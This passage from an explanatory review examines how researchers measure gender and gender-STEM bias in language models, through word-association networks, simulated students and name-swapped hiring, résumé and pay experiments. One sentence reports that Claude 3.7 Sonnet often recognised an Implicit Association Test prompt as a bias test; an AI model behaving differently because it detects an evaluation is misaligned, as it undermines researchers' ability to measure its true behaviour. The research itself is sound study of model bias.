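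The same ambiguity could affect the science words. "Man" in the sense of humankind is linked to evolution, biology and technology, as in accounts of early man and his tools. A network could therefore associate science with "man" more than with "woman" partly because of this broader meaning, which would add to the measured stereotype.

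## What the network measures capture and how far they can be read

Spreading activation scores show that a network links "gentle" more closely with women than with men, but not which words connect them. Researchers can find those words by following the network's links from one word to another, which they cannot do with a WEAT score or a list of answers from the word test.

### The words between "feminine" and "forceful"

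In their method paper, Abramski and colleagues draw diagrams of the routes from "feminine" and "masculine" to "compassionate" and "forceful", two of the adjectives in the gender test. They call these diagrams mindset streams and colour each word by how pleasant people rate it. They made diagrams for both the human network and Claude Haiku's.

In both networks, the stereotypical pairs ("feminine" with "compassionate", "masculine" with "forceful") typically have shorter paths than the counter-stereotypical pairs. In the human network, many words on the counter-stereotypical paths concern sex, but none on the stereotypical paths do. Negative words outnumber positive ones on the paths from "feminine" to "forceful", while the reverse is true from "masculine" to "compassionate". Abramski and colleagues suggest that people may judge a woman who departs from the stereotype more harshly than a man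 who does. The scores do not reflect this asymmetry, because the human network scored almost the same for both lists of adjectives.

Haiku's diagrams include "gentle", "delicate" and "goddess", but also "sissy", "bitchy", "pushy" and "weak". Its counter-stereotypical paths do not pass through words about sex, and they are longer than the human ones. The researchers take this as a sign of simpler conceptual knowledge. But Haiku's network has far fewer edges per word than the human one, and sparser networks usually have longer paths between words. A chatbot trained to avoid sexual language might also leave out words about sex for that reason alone.

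The paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other about Haiku. According to the results, Haiku's paths from "feminine" to "forceful" contain more negative words than those from "masculine" to "compassionate", as in the human network. According to the discussion, negative words link the counter-stereotypical pairs in people but not in Haiku, so human biases involve feelings while those of language models are mostly structural. That conclusion is unsupported if the results section is correct.

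Four pairs are also a small sample of the 500 that the ten gender words and 50 adjectives make, and the researchers do not explain why they chose these four. Calculating the path length and the share of negative words for all 500 would show whether the asymmetry is general or specific to "forceful".

### What a path explains

A drawn path shows only part of what produced the score. In the four-word example in the previous section, "woman" and "doctor" share an edge, so a diagram of the shortest route would show only that edge. But after four steps, "doctor" holds 17.2 of the 100 units that started at "woman", and about 7 of those units passed through "man". In a network with hundreds of thousands of edges, too many routes contribute to draw them all.

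Inferring the model's behaviour from a path is harder still. Abramski and colleagues prompted Haiku with each cue separately, "feminine" in one set of runs and "pushy" in another, and joined the responses afterwards. They describe these diagrams as a stream of thought through implicit memory, and argue that the diagrams could help policymakers, teachers and developers find the mechanisms that spread bias. But nothing in the data shows that Haiku goes through the same sequence of words when it writes about a forceful woman.

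A path therefore explains the network and suggests a hypothesis about the model. To test a path from "feminine" to "forceful" that runs through "pushy", a researcher could ask the model to describe forceful men and forceful women and count how often it calls each group pushy. Abramski and colleagues propose a related experiment for future work, editing the network to see whether the bias weakens. They also concede that it is uncertain how well free associations predict behaviour in areas such as recruitment.

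*SPAGBias* (2026) shows how researchers can look for the same association in several kinds of output, although it is not a graph method. It tests which genders models associate with 62 kinds of place. The first part asks each of six models about every place 30 times, and the second measures the probabilities that a model assigns to gender words. For the third, GPT-4 wrote 5,580 short stories set in these places, with a man, a woman or both. Readers can see in the stories who does what, which a link between a place and a gender does not show.

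### Other kinds of graph

Researchers can draw other graphs of a model's output or of the model itself, and each allows a reader to check something different.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association network | Words | A cue and a response to it | How often the model gave the response |
| Textual forma mentis network | Words | Grammatical links within a sentence | The sentence behind the link |
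| Knowledge graph | Concepts or things | Named relations, such as "is a kind of" | Whether the relation is true |
| Circuit | Parts of the model | The influence of one part on another | Whether changing a part changes the output |

The category layers in the previous section were close to knowledge graphs built from model output, because the researchers asked Mistral and Llama 3 for specific relations. This made some mistakes obvious, such as giving "table" as the opposite of "chair", though it would be a good free association. An edge between "nurse" and "woman" in an association network is harder to check, because it could stand for "most nurses are women", "nurses should be women" or a phrase the model has often seen. Only the first is a factual claim that a reader could look up.

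Circuits are the only graphs in the table that describe what happens inside the model. Researchers can study them with causal mediation analysis, which involves changing the activity of one component and measuring how much the output shifts. *GKnow* (2026) cites work that applies this method to gender bias. The method gives better evidence about causes than a path through words does, but it requires access to the model's internals, and a numbered component is much harder for a teacher to interpret than a word like "pushy".

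### The reaction-time check

The main evidence that activation levels reflect something psychological comes from the lexical decision task. People see a word, the prime, and then decide as fast as they can whether a second string of letters, the target, is a real word. They are faster when the two words are related. In the dataset paper, Abramski and colleagues took 50 targets from a published set of these experiments, each with a related and an unrelated prime. They ran spreading activation from all 100 primes in each network.

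| | Humans | Mistral | Llama 3 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size, related against unrelated primes | 0.870 | 0.859 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Correlation of activation with reaction time | −0.626 | −0.615 | −0.614 | −0.662 |

The negative correlations mean that targets with more activation had faster reaction times, as the theory predicts. The effect sizes look impressive, and they match the one for the reaction times themselves (−0.87). But 0.87 is the largest value this statistic can take with 50 pairs. If all *n* differences are positive, the sum of the positive ranks is n(n + 1)/2, and the formula in the previous section reduces to

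r = √(3(n + 1) / (2(2n + 1)))

For 50 pairs, the largest possible effect size is √(153/202), or 0.870. The human network reached this maximum, so it sent more activation from the related prime in every pair, but the score doesn't measure by how much. Mistral's score is lower, but its negative ranks still add up to only about 8 out of 1,275. The match with the reaction times shows that both effects have a consistent direction, but not whether their sizes agree.

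The choice of pairs made a consistent direction likely. The paper describes them only as a subset and does not say how they were selected, but its appendix lists them in descending order of priming effect, apart from differences small enough to come from rounding. The gap between the unrelated and related reaction times falls from 1.46 standard deviations for "Britain" (after "like" or "England") to 0.68 for "stiff" (after "pudding" or "rigid"). The list would look like this if the researchers had ranked a larger dataset and kept the top 50. If they did, the reaction times were certain to produce the maximum effect size, and the networks were tested on only the easiest pairs.

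The correlations are also less informative than they seem. Half of the 100 pairs are related and half are not, so a measure could correlate with the reaction times just by separating the two groups. A variable that is 1 for every related pair and 0 for every unrelated one has a rank correlation of −0.75 with the published reaction times, stronger than any network's. The results therefore show that the networks can tell related words from unrelated ones, but not that they can measure how closely two words are related. Correlations within the 50 related pairs would test that better, but the paper doesn't report them.

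A gender score depends on finer distinctions than the priming check does. "Coral" and "reef" are so closely associated that a network probably needs only the direct edge between them to pass the check. "Gentle" has some connection with both "woman" and "man", much of it indirect. Abramski and colleagues argue that relatedness drives priming and that a bias is a difference in relatedness, so evidence on priming also supports the bias measure. This is reasonable, but no part of the check involves gender. A more direct test would compare how fast people recognise "gentle" after "woman" and after "man" with the activation levels for the same pairs.

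### Prompts, double meanings and definitions

The association prompt's request for short answers may favour common words over phrases such as "glass ceiling", and its single example, "sea", may favour things and places over opinions. Giving people and models similar instructions makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show that the scores would be similar with different wording. Abramski and colleagues note, when discussing their results on political parties, that models' political preferences shift with the prompt.

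Words other than "man" can mix two senses in one node. Abramski and colleagues give the examples of "black" and "white", which a test of racial bias might use but which are also colours. One of their own tests has this problem because it uses "straight" as a prime for sexual orientation, while the reaction-time list includes the same word as the related prime for "narrow". Among the adjectives in the gender test, "warm" also describes weather and "tender" also describes meat. Abramski and colleagues advise choosing primes that play the same role in language, such as "woman" and "man" rather than "woman" and "sir". This matches the pairs better but does not separate the senses. Removing the ambiguous words and recalculating the scores would at least show how much those words affect the results.

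Other links are true by definition. A strong association between "mother" and "birth" is not a stereotype, but subtracting the activation that "father" sends to "birth" would produce a difference that looks like one. "Nurturing" is less clear, since it can refer to breastfeeding or to a personality trait that people expect of women. *GKnow* examines how gender bias is entangled with factual gender. The problem should be smaller for science and the arts, because the definitions of "physics" and "poetry" don't refer to men or women.

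### How much 125 differences are worth

A common approximation shows how much it could matter that each adjective appears five times among the 125 differences behind a gender score. If the differences for one adjective correlate with each other at ρ, the 125 values carry about as much information as

125 / (1 + 4ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that is about 42, and each Z falls by a factor of √3. Haiku's score for male-stereotyped words would drop from a Z of 4.6 to 2.7, which is still significant at the usual 5% level. Mistral's would drop from 2.2 to 1.3, which is not. The real correlation could be higher or lower, and Abramski and colleagues do not report it.

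The primes create a second dependence, because each one affects 25 differences in a list. If "mother" has unusually strong links to words about character in general, it can push many differences in the same direction. The researchers could drop one pair of primes at a time and see whether the scores stay similar. They do not discuss this problem in either paper, although their diagrams of the individual activation levels make unusual primes easy to see.

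### A normalisation chosen for its result

The gender test rescales the columns and rows of activation levels by dividing them by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The alternative is to divide by the L1 norm, the plain sum. Abramski and colleagues report that both norms gave the same pattern for gender stereotypes and for positive and negative views of religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations, but different results for emotions towards Democrats and Republicans.

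That test starts activation at "democrat" and "republican" and compares how much of it reaches nearly 1,000 words for each of eight emotions. With the L2 norm, each network linked all eight emotions more strongly with one party. The human network, for example, linked both joy and sadness more strongly with Republicans. The researchers found this odd because Robert Plutchik's theory of emotions treats joy and sadness as opposites. With the L1 norm, the human network linked positive emotions such as joy and trust with Democrats and negative ones with Republicans, so the researchers used that norm instead.

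The L2 results may have looked strange because dividing by the L2 norm changes the comparison between primes. The norm is larger for a prime that concentrates its activation on a few words, so dividing by it shrinks that prime's values for other words. Dividing by the column sum leaves the comparison unchanged. Every prime starts with the same amount of activation and none of it leaves the network, so every column has the same sum.

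Suppose one prime leaves 70, 12, 9 and 9 units on four words, and another leaves 40, 10, 25 and 25. The second word receives 12 units from the first prime and 10 from the second. Dividing by the L1 norm, which is 100 for both primes, preserves this order. Dividing by the L2 norms, which are about 72 and 54, gives 0.17 and 0.18 and reverses it. L2 normalization favors the prime with the more even spread on most words, whether they are happy or sad. Rescaling the rows afterwards cannot change which value is larger.

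This is a good reason to prefer the L1 norm for this test, but the researchers chose it because it produced the pattern they expected, which they describe as an example of using theory to set parameters. A theory can guide such a choice before anyone sees the results, but if researchers use it to decide which results to keep, the agreement between those results and the theory is no longer evidence. The L1 norm did not produce the expected pattern consistently either. Mistral's network still linked all eight emotions more strongly with Republicans, though not all of those differences were significant.

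### Do the same features mean the same thing?

Comparing human and model scores also assumes that a network feature means the same thing in both. Psychologists check this by testing whether a measure relates to other variables in the same way across groups. In *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students*, Ciringione, Franchino and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with math anxiety.

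The researchers built a separate network for each of 70 Italian psychology students, and repeated the study with 57 others and a mostly different set of cues. The students also completed a questionnaire about how anxious they felt in situations such as taking a maths exam, splitting a bill or watching someone solve an algebra problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each simulated 300 students doing the same tasks. The researchers used regression to predict the anxiety scores from up to four features: the number of words linked to "anxiety", the number linked to "math", and the student's ratings of those two words.

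| | First student sample | Second student sample | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 | 57 | 300 | 300 |
| Total anxiety score, mean (standard deviation) | 48.8 (13.2) | 51.8 (16.8) | 74.4 (5.5) | 62.2 (8.9) |
| Words linked to "anxiety", mean (standard deviation) | 6.3 (1.9) | 7.2 (2.9) | 5.5 (0.6) | 5.6 (0.5) |
| Variance explained: total anxiety | 23.8% | 34.7% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
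| Variance explained: being evaluated | 19.9% | 40.5% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Variance explained: everyday situations | 19.2% | 27.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Variance explained: watching others | 18.5% | 13.1% | 1.7% | 15.4% |

For real students, the most consistent predictor was the number of words linked to "anxiety". Its coefficients for the total score were 0.542 and 0.642, compared with 0.096 for GPT-4o and a non-significant 0.012 for GPT-3.5. At most three of those links can come from a student's answers to the cue "anxiety", so the rest come from answering other cues with "anxiety". The number of links could therefore reflect general anxiety as much as math anxiety, especially since no feature of the word "math" correlated with anxiety scores in the first sample.

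Ciringione and colleagues conclude that language models lack the emotional experience that ties anxiety to associations in people. The figures for GPT-3.5 fit this, but those for GPT-4o are more mixed. GPT-4o's simulated students with more links to "anxiety" and lower ratings of "math" had significantly higher total scores, which is the pattern the researchers expected in people. For anxiety about watching others do maths, the network features explained more of the variance in GPT-4o's data than in the second student sample.

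The simulated students were also too similar to one another for a fair comparison. The correlation between the total anxiety score and the number of words linked to "anxiety" was 0.42 and 0.58 in the two student samples but only 0.13 in GPT-4o's. Correlations shrink when people vary little. Multiplying each correlation by the ratio of the two standard deviations gives the average rise in the anxiety score for each extra word, which was 2.9 and 3.4 points for the students and 2.1 for GPT-4o (with an uncertainty range of about 0.3 to 4). The relationship may therefore be about as steep in GPT-4o's data but hard to see because nearly all its simulated students gave similar answers.

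The prompts probably contributed to the lack of variety. Each profile gave the student's gender, age, year of study and wealth, but not their level of anxiety, so the model had little basis for making one student consistently more anxious than another across two different tasks. Adding a level of anxiety to each profile would test whether the model can connect it to word associations when it doesn't have to invent the differences first.

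The same data show how much a role and a list of cues can change a network. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 rated "math" negatively when it answered without a role. When it answered as an Italian psychology student, it rated "math" positively whether the student's anxiety score was high or low, while the real students rated it negatively. The new list of cues may be partly responsible, because it included "anxiety" and "exam", and a word's label depends on the ratings of all the other words. The language and the model version may also have differed.

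### Overlap between mathematics and anxiety

Gariboldi and colleagues compared people and simulated students by counting shared associations. Their study has 994 observations, of which 388 come from gpt-oss-20b imitating students. For each group they collected the words linked to "mathematics" and the words linked to "anxiety", and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

J = number of words in both sets / number of words in at least one set

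The similarity between the words linked to "mathematics" and those linked to "anxiety" was 0.13 for psychology students with high math anxiety, between 0.02 and 0.04 for human groups with low anxiety, and below 0.02 for gpt-oss. Among the highly anxious psychology students, "mathematics" had 179 links and "anxiety" had 252, so a similarity of 0.13 means that about 50 words were linked to both. Two random sets of those sizes from the same network would share about 13 words, though common words would raise that figure somewhat. The overlap in this group is therefore well above what the size of the sets would produce.

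The evidence of a difference between people and the model is weaker outside this group. The simulated psychology students with high anxiety had a network of 1,025 words, compared with 3,475 for the real ones. Neither "mathematics" nor "anxiety" was among the simulated network's best-connected words, so each had at most 54 links. With sets that small, a similarity below 0.02 means no more than two shared words, and one or two more would raise the model's similarity to that of the human groups with low anxiety. Even though the researchers had selected the simulated students with the highest anxiety scores, gpt-oss did not reproduce the much greater overlap found in the most anxious real students.

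Gariboldi and colleagues also found that gpt-oss described science in more abstract words, such as "theory" and "analysis", than random lists contained. They take this as a sign that the model lacks experience of classrooms and laboratories. But the real psychology students' words for science were also more abstract than random lists, by a smaller margin. The researchers made up to 132 such comparisons (11 subjects or educational terms in 12 networks) with a 10% significance threshold. Chance alone would produce about 13 significant results, and they report 22.

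gpt-oss matched people better at the level of whole groups. Like the real students, it associated science with positive words and statistics with negative ones. All the human groups also linked "scientist" with "crazy", but this stereotype did not appear in the model's answers. A model can thus reproduce a group's general attitude to a subject without reproducing the associations that distinguish its members.

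These studies had models imitate Italian students, whereas Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku answered without a role, so the studies do not directly test the gender networks. They do show that giving people and a model the same task is not enough to make their scores equivalent. The gender networks have been checked against human behaviour only with reaction times, and all three models passed about as well as the human network did. Because they all passed, this check cannot explain why Llama 3's gender scores differ so much from Haiku's.

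## Experiments that change only the gender in the prompt

To find out whether a model treats men and women differently, researchers can give it the same task twice and change only the gender. One prompt might ask the model to score Emily's CV and the other James's, with every other word the same. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) used a simple version of this design in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts asking ChatGPT-5.0 to write a letter recommending an applicant for training in orthopaedic surgery. The prompts in each pair differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns. A program then scored each letter on 28 categories of words and four summary measures.

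The researchers compared the letters with a paired t-test, which uses the statistic

t = mean of d / (standard deviation of d / √n)

where d is the difference between the two letters in one pair and n is the number of pairs. Some prompts describe a closer relationship between mentor and applicant than others, and those would probably produce warmer letters for anyone. Subtracting within pairs removes this variation, which makes a gender difference easier to see. But with 32 measures and the usual 5% threshold, one or two would probably look significant by chance even if ChatGPT treated everyone the same.

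Because nothing else in the prompt changes, a consistent difference between the outputs must come from the changed words. Association tests show only which words a model puts together, so they can't establish that changing those words changes the output. The design comes from correspondence studies, in which researchers send fictitious job applications to real employers. An employer would notice the same CV under two names, so those researchers usually vary the applications and assign the names at random. A model in a new conversation has no record of the first CV, so researchers can test the same model on both versions.

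One pair of answers is not enough to show gender bias, because outputs vary from run to run. Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. A researcher who scored the same CV once under the name Emily and once under the name James could mistake that variation for discrimination.

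### What else a name signals

"Emily" and "James" also suggest an age, a social class and an ethnic background. If a researcher replaces "James" with "Keisha", a lower score could be a response to gender, race or both. Brookings reports a simulation of résumé screening in which some systems discriminated by gender and race, especially against Black men. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reports that this University of Washington study ran 27 tests, covering three models and nine occupations, and that the models chose men's and women's names at equal rates in only 37% of them. Comparing all the men with all the women would not have shown that Black men were at a particular disadvantage.

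Researchers can reduce the problem by using many names and matching them for race and popularity. They can also state the gender outright, for example by adding "the applicant is a woman". That removes the extra signals, but few real CVs contain such a line. The model may also recognise the prompt as a bias test, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did with the Implicit Association Test in Lee and Lai's experiment.

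### When the model has to choose one candidate

Some experiments show the model both candidates and ask it to pick one, as in the decision test of Bai and colleagues. The order of the candidates can matter far more than their gender. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of mixed pairs, but it chose the candidate in its favoured position in the list 92.8% of the time. If women and men were in that position equally often, the model would have chosen a woman there about 98% of the time and a man there about 88% of the time.

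Researchers usually control for order effects by showing each pair of candidates in both orders. This can create a false impression of fairness, because a model that always picks the first candidate will pick women exactly half the time. *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* tested three models on assigning nurses to tasks. In technical and educational tasks, the models chose candidate A every time, so men and women were chosen equally often. The models gave the two candidates identical suitability scores in 99% of cases, which suggests that they had no basis for a choice and chose by order instead.

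The same models did respond to gender when the task involved intimate care. Changing the patient's gender switched the choice from the female nurse to the male nurse 57 times and never switched it the other way. The patient's gender caused these switches, but whether they show bias is debatable, because some patients prefer a nurse of their own sex.

### The PNAS résumé study

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026, studied how language models write and screen résumés. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per occupation from each model, and randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompt. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме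 и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as OpenAI's GPT 5.4, xAI's Grok 4.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

The researchers had registered the plan two years earlier as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024). It listed three conditions: the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, that the job seeker is a man, or nothing about gender. The two main outcomes were gender differences in the CVs and in the rates at which they passed screening. Registration makes it harder for researchers to test many outcomes and report only the striking ones.

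The differences began with the writing. Antipov reports that the models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender from the résumés, and trained a separate program to predict which gender the model had been given. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing if half the résumés were for women.

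The 81% figure shows that gender affected the wording, but not how much the difference would matter to an employer. A program can use small, regular differences that no reader would notice. Bot Mutiny notes that the figure applies to the experimental texts, not to real applicants' résumés. Making applications sound less feminine wouldn't necessarily help women, either. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites research in which women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs.

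Next, the models scored the applicants and recommended salaries.

| Result | Occupations | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability score | Up to 10% women | About 2.7% lower |
| Suitability score | More than 80% women | Higher by about the same amount |
| Suitability score | All 98 | Almost no difference |
| Chance of passing the first screening | Less than 10% women | 4.8 percentage points lower |
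| Recommended pay, with gender stated | All 98 | 1.6% lower |

A small difference in scores can have a larger effect on who gets an interview. Suppose men's scores average 75 and women's average 73, both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 85. About 20% of the men and 16% of the women will get an interview, so an average score that is 2.7% lower reduces a woman's chance by about a fifth. The real gap of 4.8 percentage points reduces a woman's chance by about a tenth if half the men pass, but by almost half if only one man in ten passes.

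The screening gap has two possible sources: the model may have written a weaker CV for the woman, or it may mark her down for being a woman. Crossing the texts with the gender labels separates them. If S is the score for a text with a label, then

S(Emily's text, woman) − S(James's text, man) = [S(Emily's text, woman) − S(Emily's text, man)] + [S(Emily's text, man) − S(James's text, man)]

The first bracket changes only the label, and the second changes only the text. If the scores are 77 for Emily's text as a woman's, 78 for the same text as a man's and 80 for James's text, the label lowers Emily's score by one point and the wording lowers it by two. Antipov reports that both contributed to the gap in the study. An employer who hides the applicant's gender would therefore remove only part of the gap.

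Telling the models to be neutral had little effect. Detailed information about an applicant's education and experience made the CVs less stereotyped, probably because it left less for the models to invent, but the bias in scoring remained. Telling the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the original gap. A company that relies on one of these instructions could leave the original bias in place or create a much larger one against men.

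### What the résumé study shows about STEM

The reported results group occupations by the share of women in them, so they don't give a single figure for STEM. Antipov's headline mentions women in IT, but the article gives no separate result for IT jobs. Women make up well over a tenth of software developers in the United States, so the 2.7% gap may not apply to Emily's programming application. It is more relevant to the engineering jobs in which women are rarest.

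Biology is a useful contrast because many biological occupations in the United States have close to equal numbers of men and women. If the models' scores follow the gender make-up of each occupation, women should face little disadvantage in these jobs. If the scores reflect a general association between science and men, women should do worse in biology than in non-scientific jobs with the same gender balance. Comparing STEM and non-STEM occupations with similar shares of women would separate these explanations, and 98 occupations may be enough to do this roughly.

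### How an average can hide bias

The average gap in scores was almost zero because women's losses in some occupations offset their gains in others. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) quotes Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School as saying that an AI can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. That is probably a slight overstatement, since some occupations between the two extremes are likely to have gaps close to zero. But a woman who misses an engineering shortlist, or a man who misses a nursing one, isn't helped by an advantage that others of the same gender have in another occupation.

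An average also depends on which jobs the researchers choose:

average gap = sum over occupations of (share of tests in the occupation × gap in the occupation)

The average gender gap a study finds can depend on its mix of jobs, even when the model's behaviour is the same. Suppose a model scores women 2.7% lower than men in every male-dominated job and 2.7% higher in every female-dominated one. A study with ten jobs of each kind would find no average gap. A study with six male-dominated and 14 female-dominated jobs would find that the model favours women by about 1.1%, and one with those numbers reversed would find that it favours men by the same amount.

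Carrasco Farré thinks this cancelling explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It is probably one reason, but the models also changed. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), an abstract for the same project, reported that leading models discriminated against women overall, most of all in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. In the project's 2026 paper, the overall screening gap had almost disappeared, but the disadvantage in male-dominated jobs remained.

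It helps to separate a model's general preference from its stereotype. A researcher can fit a line to the results:

gap = a + b × (share of women in the occupation − 50%)

Here the gap is women's average score minus men's, *a* is the gap in an occupation with equal numbers of each, and *b* is how much the gap grows as the share of women rises. A positive *a* means the model generally favours women, while a positive *b* means the gap shifts towards whichever gender is already more common in the job. Both can be positive at once. For example, a model that scores women 1% higher in engineering and 6% higher in nursing favours women in both jobs but still follows the stereotype, which the engineering scores alone would not show.

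### Models that favour women

Several experiments have found an overall preference for women. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so that a stronger CV would help each gender once. All 22 models chose the woman's CV more often.

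*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measured how often 13 models accepted male and female candidates. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest type of model discussed in the paper, significantly favoured men. Ten others favoured women, by 0.18 percentage points (Gemma-4-31B) to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap. Models that favoured women more also tended to favour Black candidates more. The study suggests that developers' alignment training produced both preferences.

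A statistically significant gap can still be tiny, and 0.18 points is only 18 more acceptances in 10,000. If a model accepted half the CVs and its answers to the two versions were unrelated, a researcher would need about 590,000 CVs of each gender for a gap that small to reach the 5% significance threshold. If its answers agreed in 99% of pairs, about 12,000 pairs would be enough. Needing fewer CVs is a major advantage of changing only the gender and keeping the rest of the CV the same.

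*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), a larger study covering 177 occupations, also links the preference to alignment. In its first version, which tested 27 models (the revised version has 29), the models favored women and Black candidates over otherwise comparable men and white candidates, and put disabled candidates at a disadvantage. Training meant to remove discrimination could plausibly have overcorrected for the groups developers had in mind and done less for others, though this pattern alone doesn't prove that it did.

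Not all models prefer women. eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’* describes an experiment in which Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi asked mid-sized open-source models to choose between equally qualified men and women, using 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Women did worse in male-dominated occupations and better in female-dominated ones, as in the PNAS study. This agreement is encouraging because the two studies used different models, countries and tasks.

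The format of the task can also change the result for a single model. In *FAIRE* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B gave men's and women's résumés almost the same scores, with differences of no more than 0.08. When it ranked one man and one woman instead, women's average rank was 1.38 and men's was 1.62, so the woman came first about 62% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku put the man first about 63% of the time. A ranking forces the model to separate candidates it might otherwise score equally, so even a slight preference can decide the order.

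These results don't rule out gender-STEM stereotypes. The finding for GPT-5.4-mini, for example, could mean that the model treated men and women equally in every job, or that it favored men in some jobs and women in others and the gaps cancelled out. Reporting the gap separately for engineering, nursing and other occupations would show which. A consistent preference for women would also be unequal treatment, and could cause allocative harm to men if an employer acted on it.

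### Advice about pay

*Does language and consequently LLMs amplify gender stereotypes?* (Wössner, 2026) cites a 2026 preprint by Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo as evidence that models used in hiring may favor women for a job and still recommend lower pay for them. In the PNAS study, the average gap was close to zero for scores but 1.6% for recommended pay, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000.

The pay difference could reach about $186 a month in occupations where men's and women's real salaries differ most, which suggests that the models partly reproduce existing pay differences. A model that has learned that women in a job earn less may suggest a lower salary when asked what a particular woman should earn. The lower figure might describe the labour market accurately, but an applicant may take it for an objective assessment of her work and ask for less, which could help keep women's pay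 lower.

The gap in the models' recommendations is much smaller than the real pay gap, as Carrasco Farré points out, so following the advice could even narrow the difference in places where women now ask for far less than men. Whether it does depends on what people would have asked for without the model, when they might have relied on a friend's guess or a salary website. The experiment doesn't measure that, because it only compares the model's advice to women with its advice to men.

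The results depended on how the prompt indicated gender. When the PNAS study used male and female names instead of an explicit statement, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite. A result from a prompt that says "I am a woman" therefore may not hold for a prompt signed "Emily".

Scripps News' *AI may be shortchanging American women at the negotiating table* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and MIT analysed 86,000 AI responses and found that the same candidate received very different salary advice depending on gender. Readers need the size of the difference in dollars for particular jobs to judge how serious it is, because even a trivial gap can be statistically significant in a sample of 86,000.

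### Advice about careers and schoolwork

Career advice may differ in its wording even when the recommendation is the same. In an experiment with simulated Italian graduates under 35, the job titles a model suggested to women and men did not differ significantly, but it tended to describe the women as emotional and empathetic and the men as strategic and analytical. Comparing only the job titles would have missed this difference. A graduate who reads that her strength is empathy might take it as a reason to avoid engineering, though the experiment did not measure anyone's choices.

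For advice about degrees, both halves of the comparison are essential. If a model recommends physics to 80% of girls, that figure means little until it has answered the same question about boys with the same marks and interests. A further comparison is also useful. If the model recommends physics to 80% of girls and 90% of boys, and literature to 70% of girls and 80% of boys, it is less encouraging to girls in general but shows no gender-STEM stereotype. The stereotype would appear as a larger gap in physics than in literature:

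(boys' rate for physics − girls' rate for physics) − (boys' rate for literature − girls' rate for literature)

In this example the result is 10 − 10 = 0 percentage points.

The same comparison would work for tutoring and grading. A researcher could submit the same flawed algebra solution twice, once as Emily's and once as James's, then compare the marks, the number of hints and the difficulty of the next exercise. Comparing only the marks could miss differences that matter in teaching. For example, the model might give both students 6 out of 10 but offer James a harder problem and Emily reassurance. Repeating the experiment with an essay would show whether the difference was specific to mathematics.

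### Language associated with women

A prompt can suggest its writer's gender without stating it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University studied this by rewriting prompts for workplace emails, job applications and resignation letters. Dunham reports that they added features more common in women's writing: hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", collective phrases such as "our team", and adjectives such as "lovely". The four models tested, GPT-4, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, all responded to the rewritten prompts with less complex and less formal text, at a lower school grade level.

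The models' copying of the user's style accounted for about a third of the difference at most, and in most cases for much less, according to Katherine Van Koevering, who led the study. The researchers tested this by comparing the complexity of each prompt with that of the reply. Adding a typically male or female name had almost no effect, so auditors who swapped only the names would have concluded that these models treated men and women alike.

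Strictly speaking, this experiment changed the language and not the gender. A man who writes "maybe" and "lovely" should get the same simpler reply, and a woman who avoids such words should not. The effect on women as a group depends on how much more often they write this way:

average gap = effect of the language × (share of women who use it − share of men who use it)

Suppose the language lowers a reply by one grade level, and 60% of women and 40% of men use it. The average gap between replies to men and replies to women would then be only 0.2 of a grade level. The Johns Hopkins experiment measures how much the language changes a reply, but estimating how often men and women use it would require a sample of what real users type.

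A simpler email may also not be worse. Many employers prefer plain writing, and a lower grade level can mean shorter sentences. When the researchers asked an AI to compare the outputs, it usually rated those from man-associated prompts as more authoritative and competent, but that AI may associate formal language with competence. Ratings from managers who hadn't seen the prompts would be better evidence of what happens at work.

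### Outside the paired prompt

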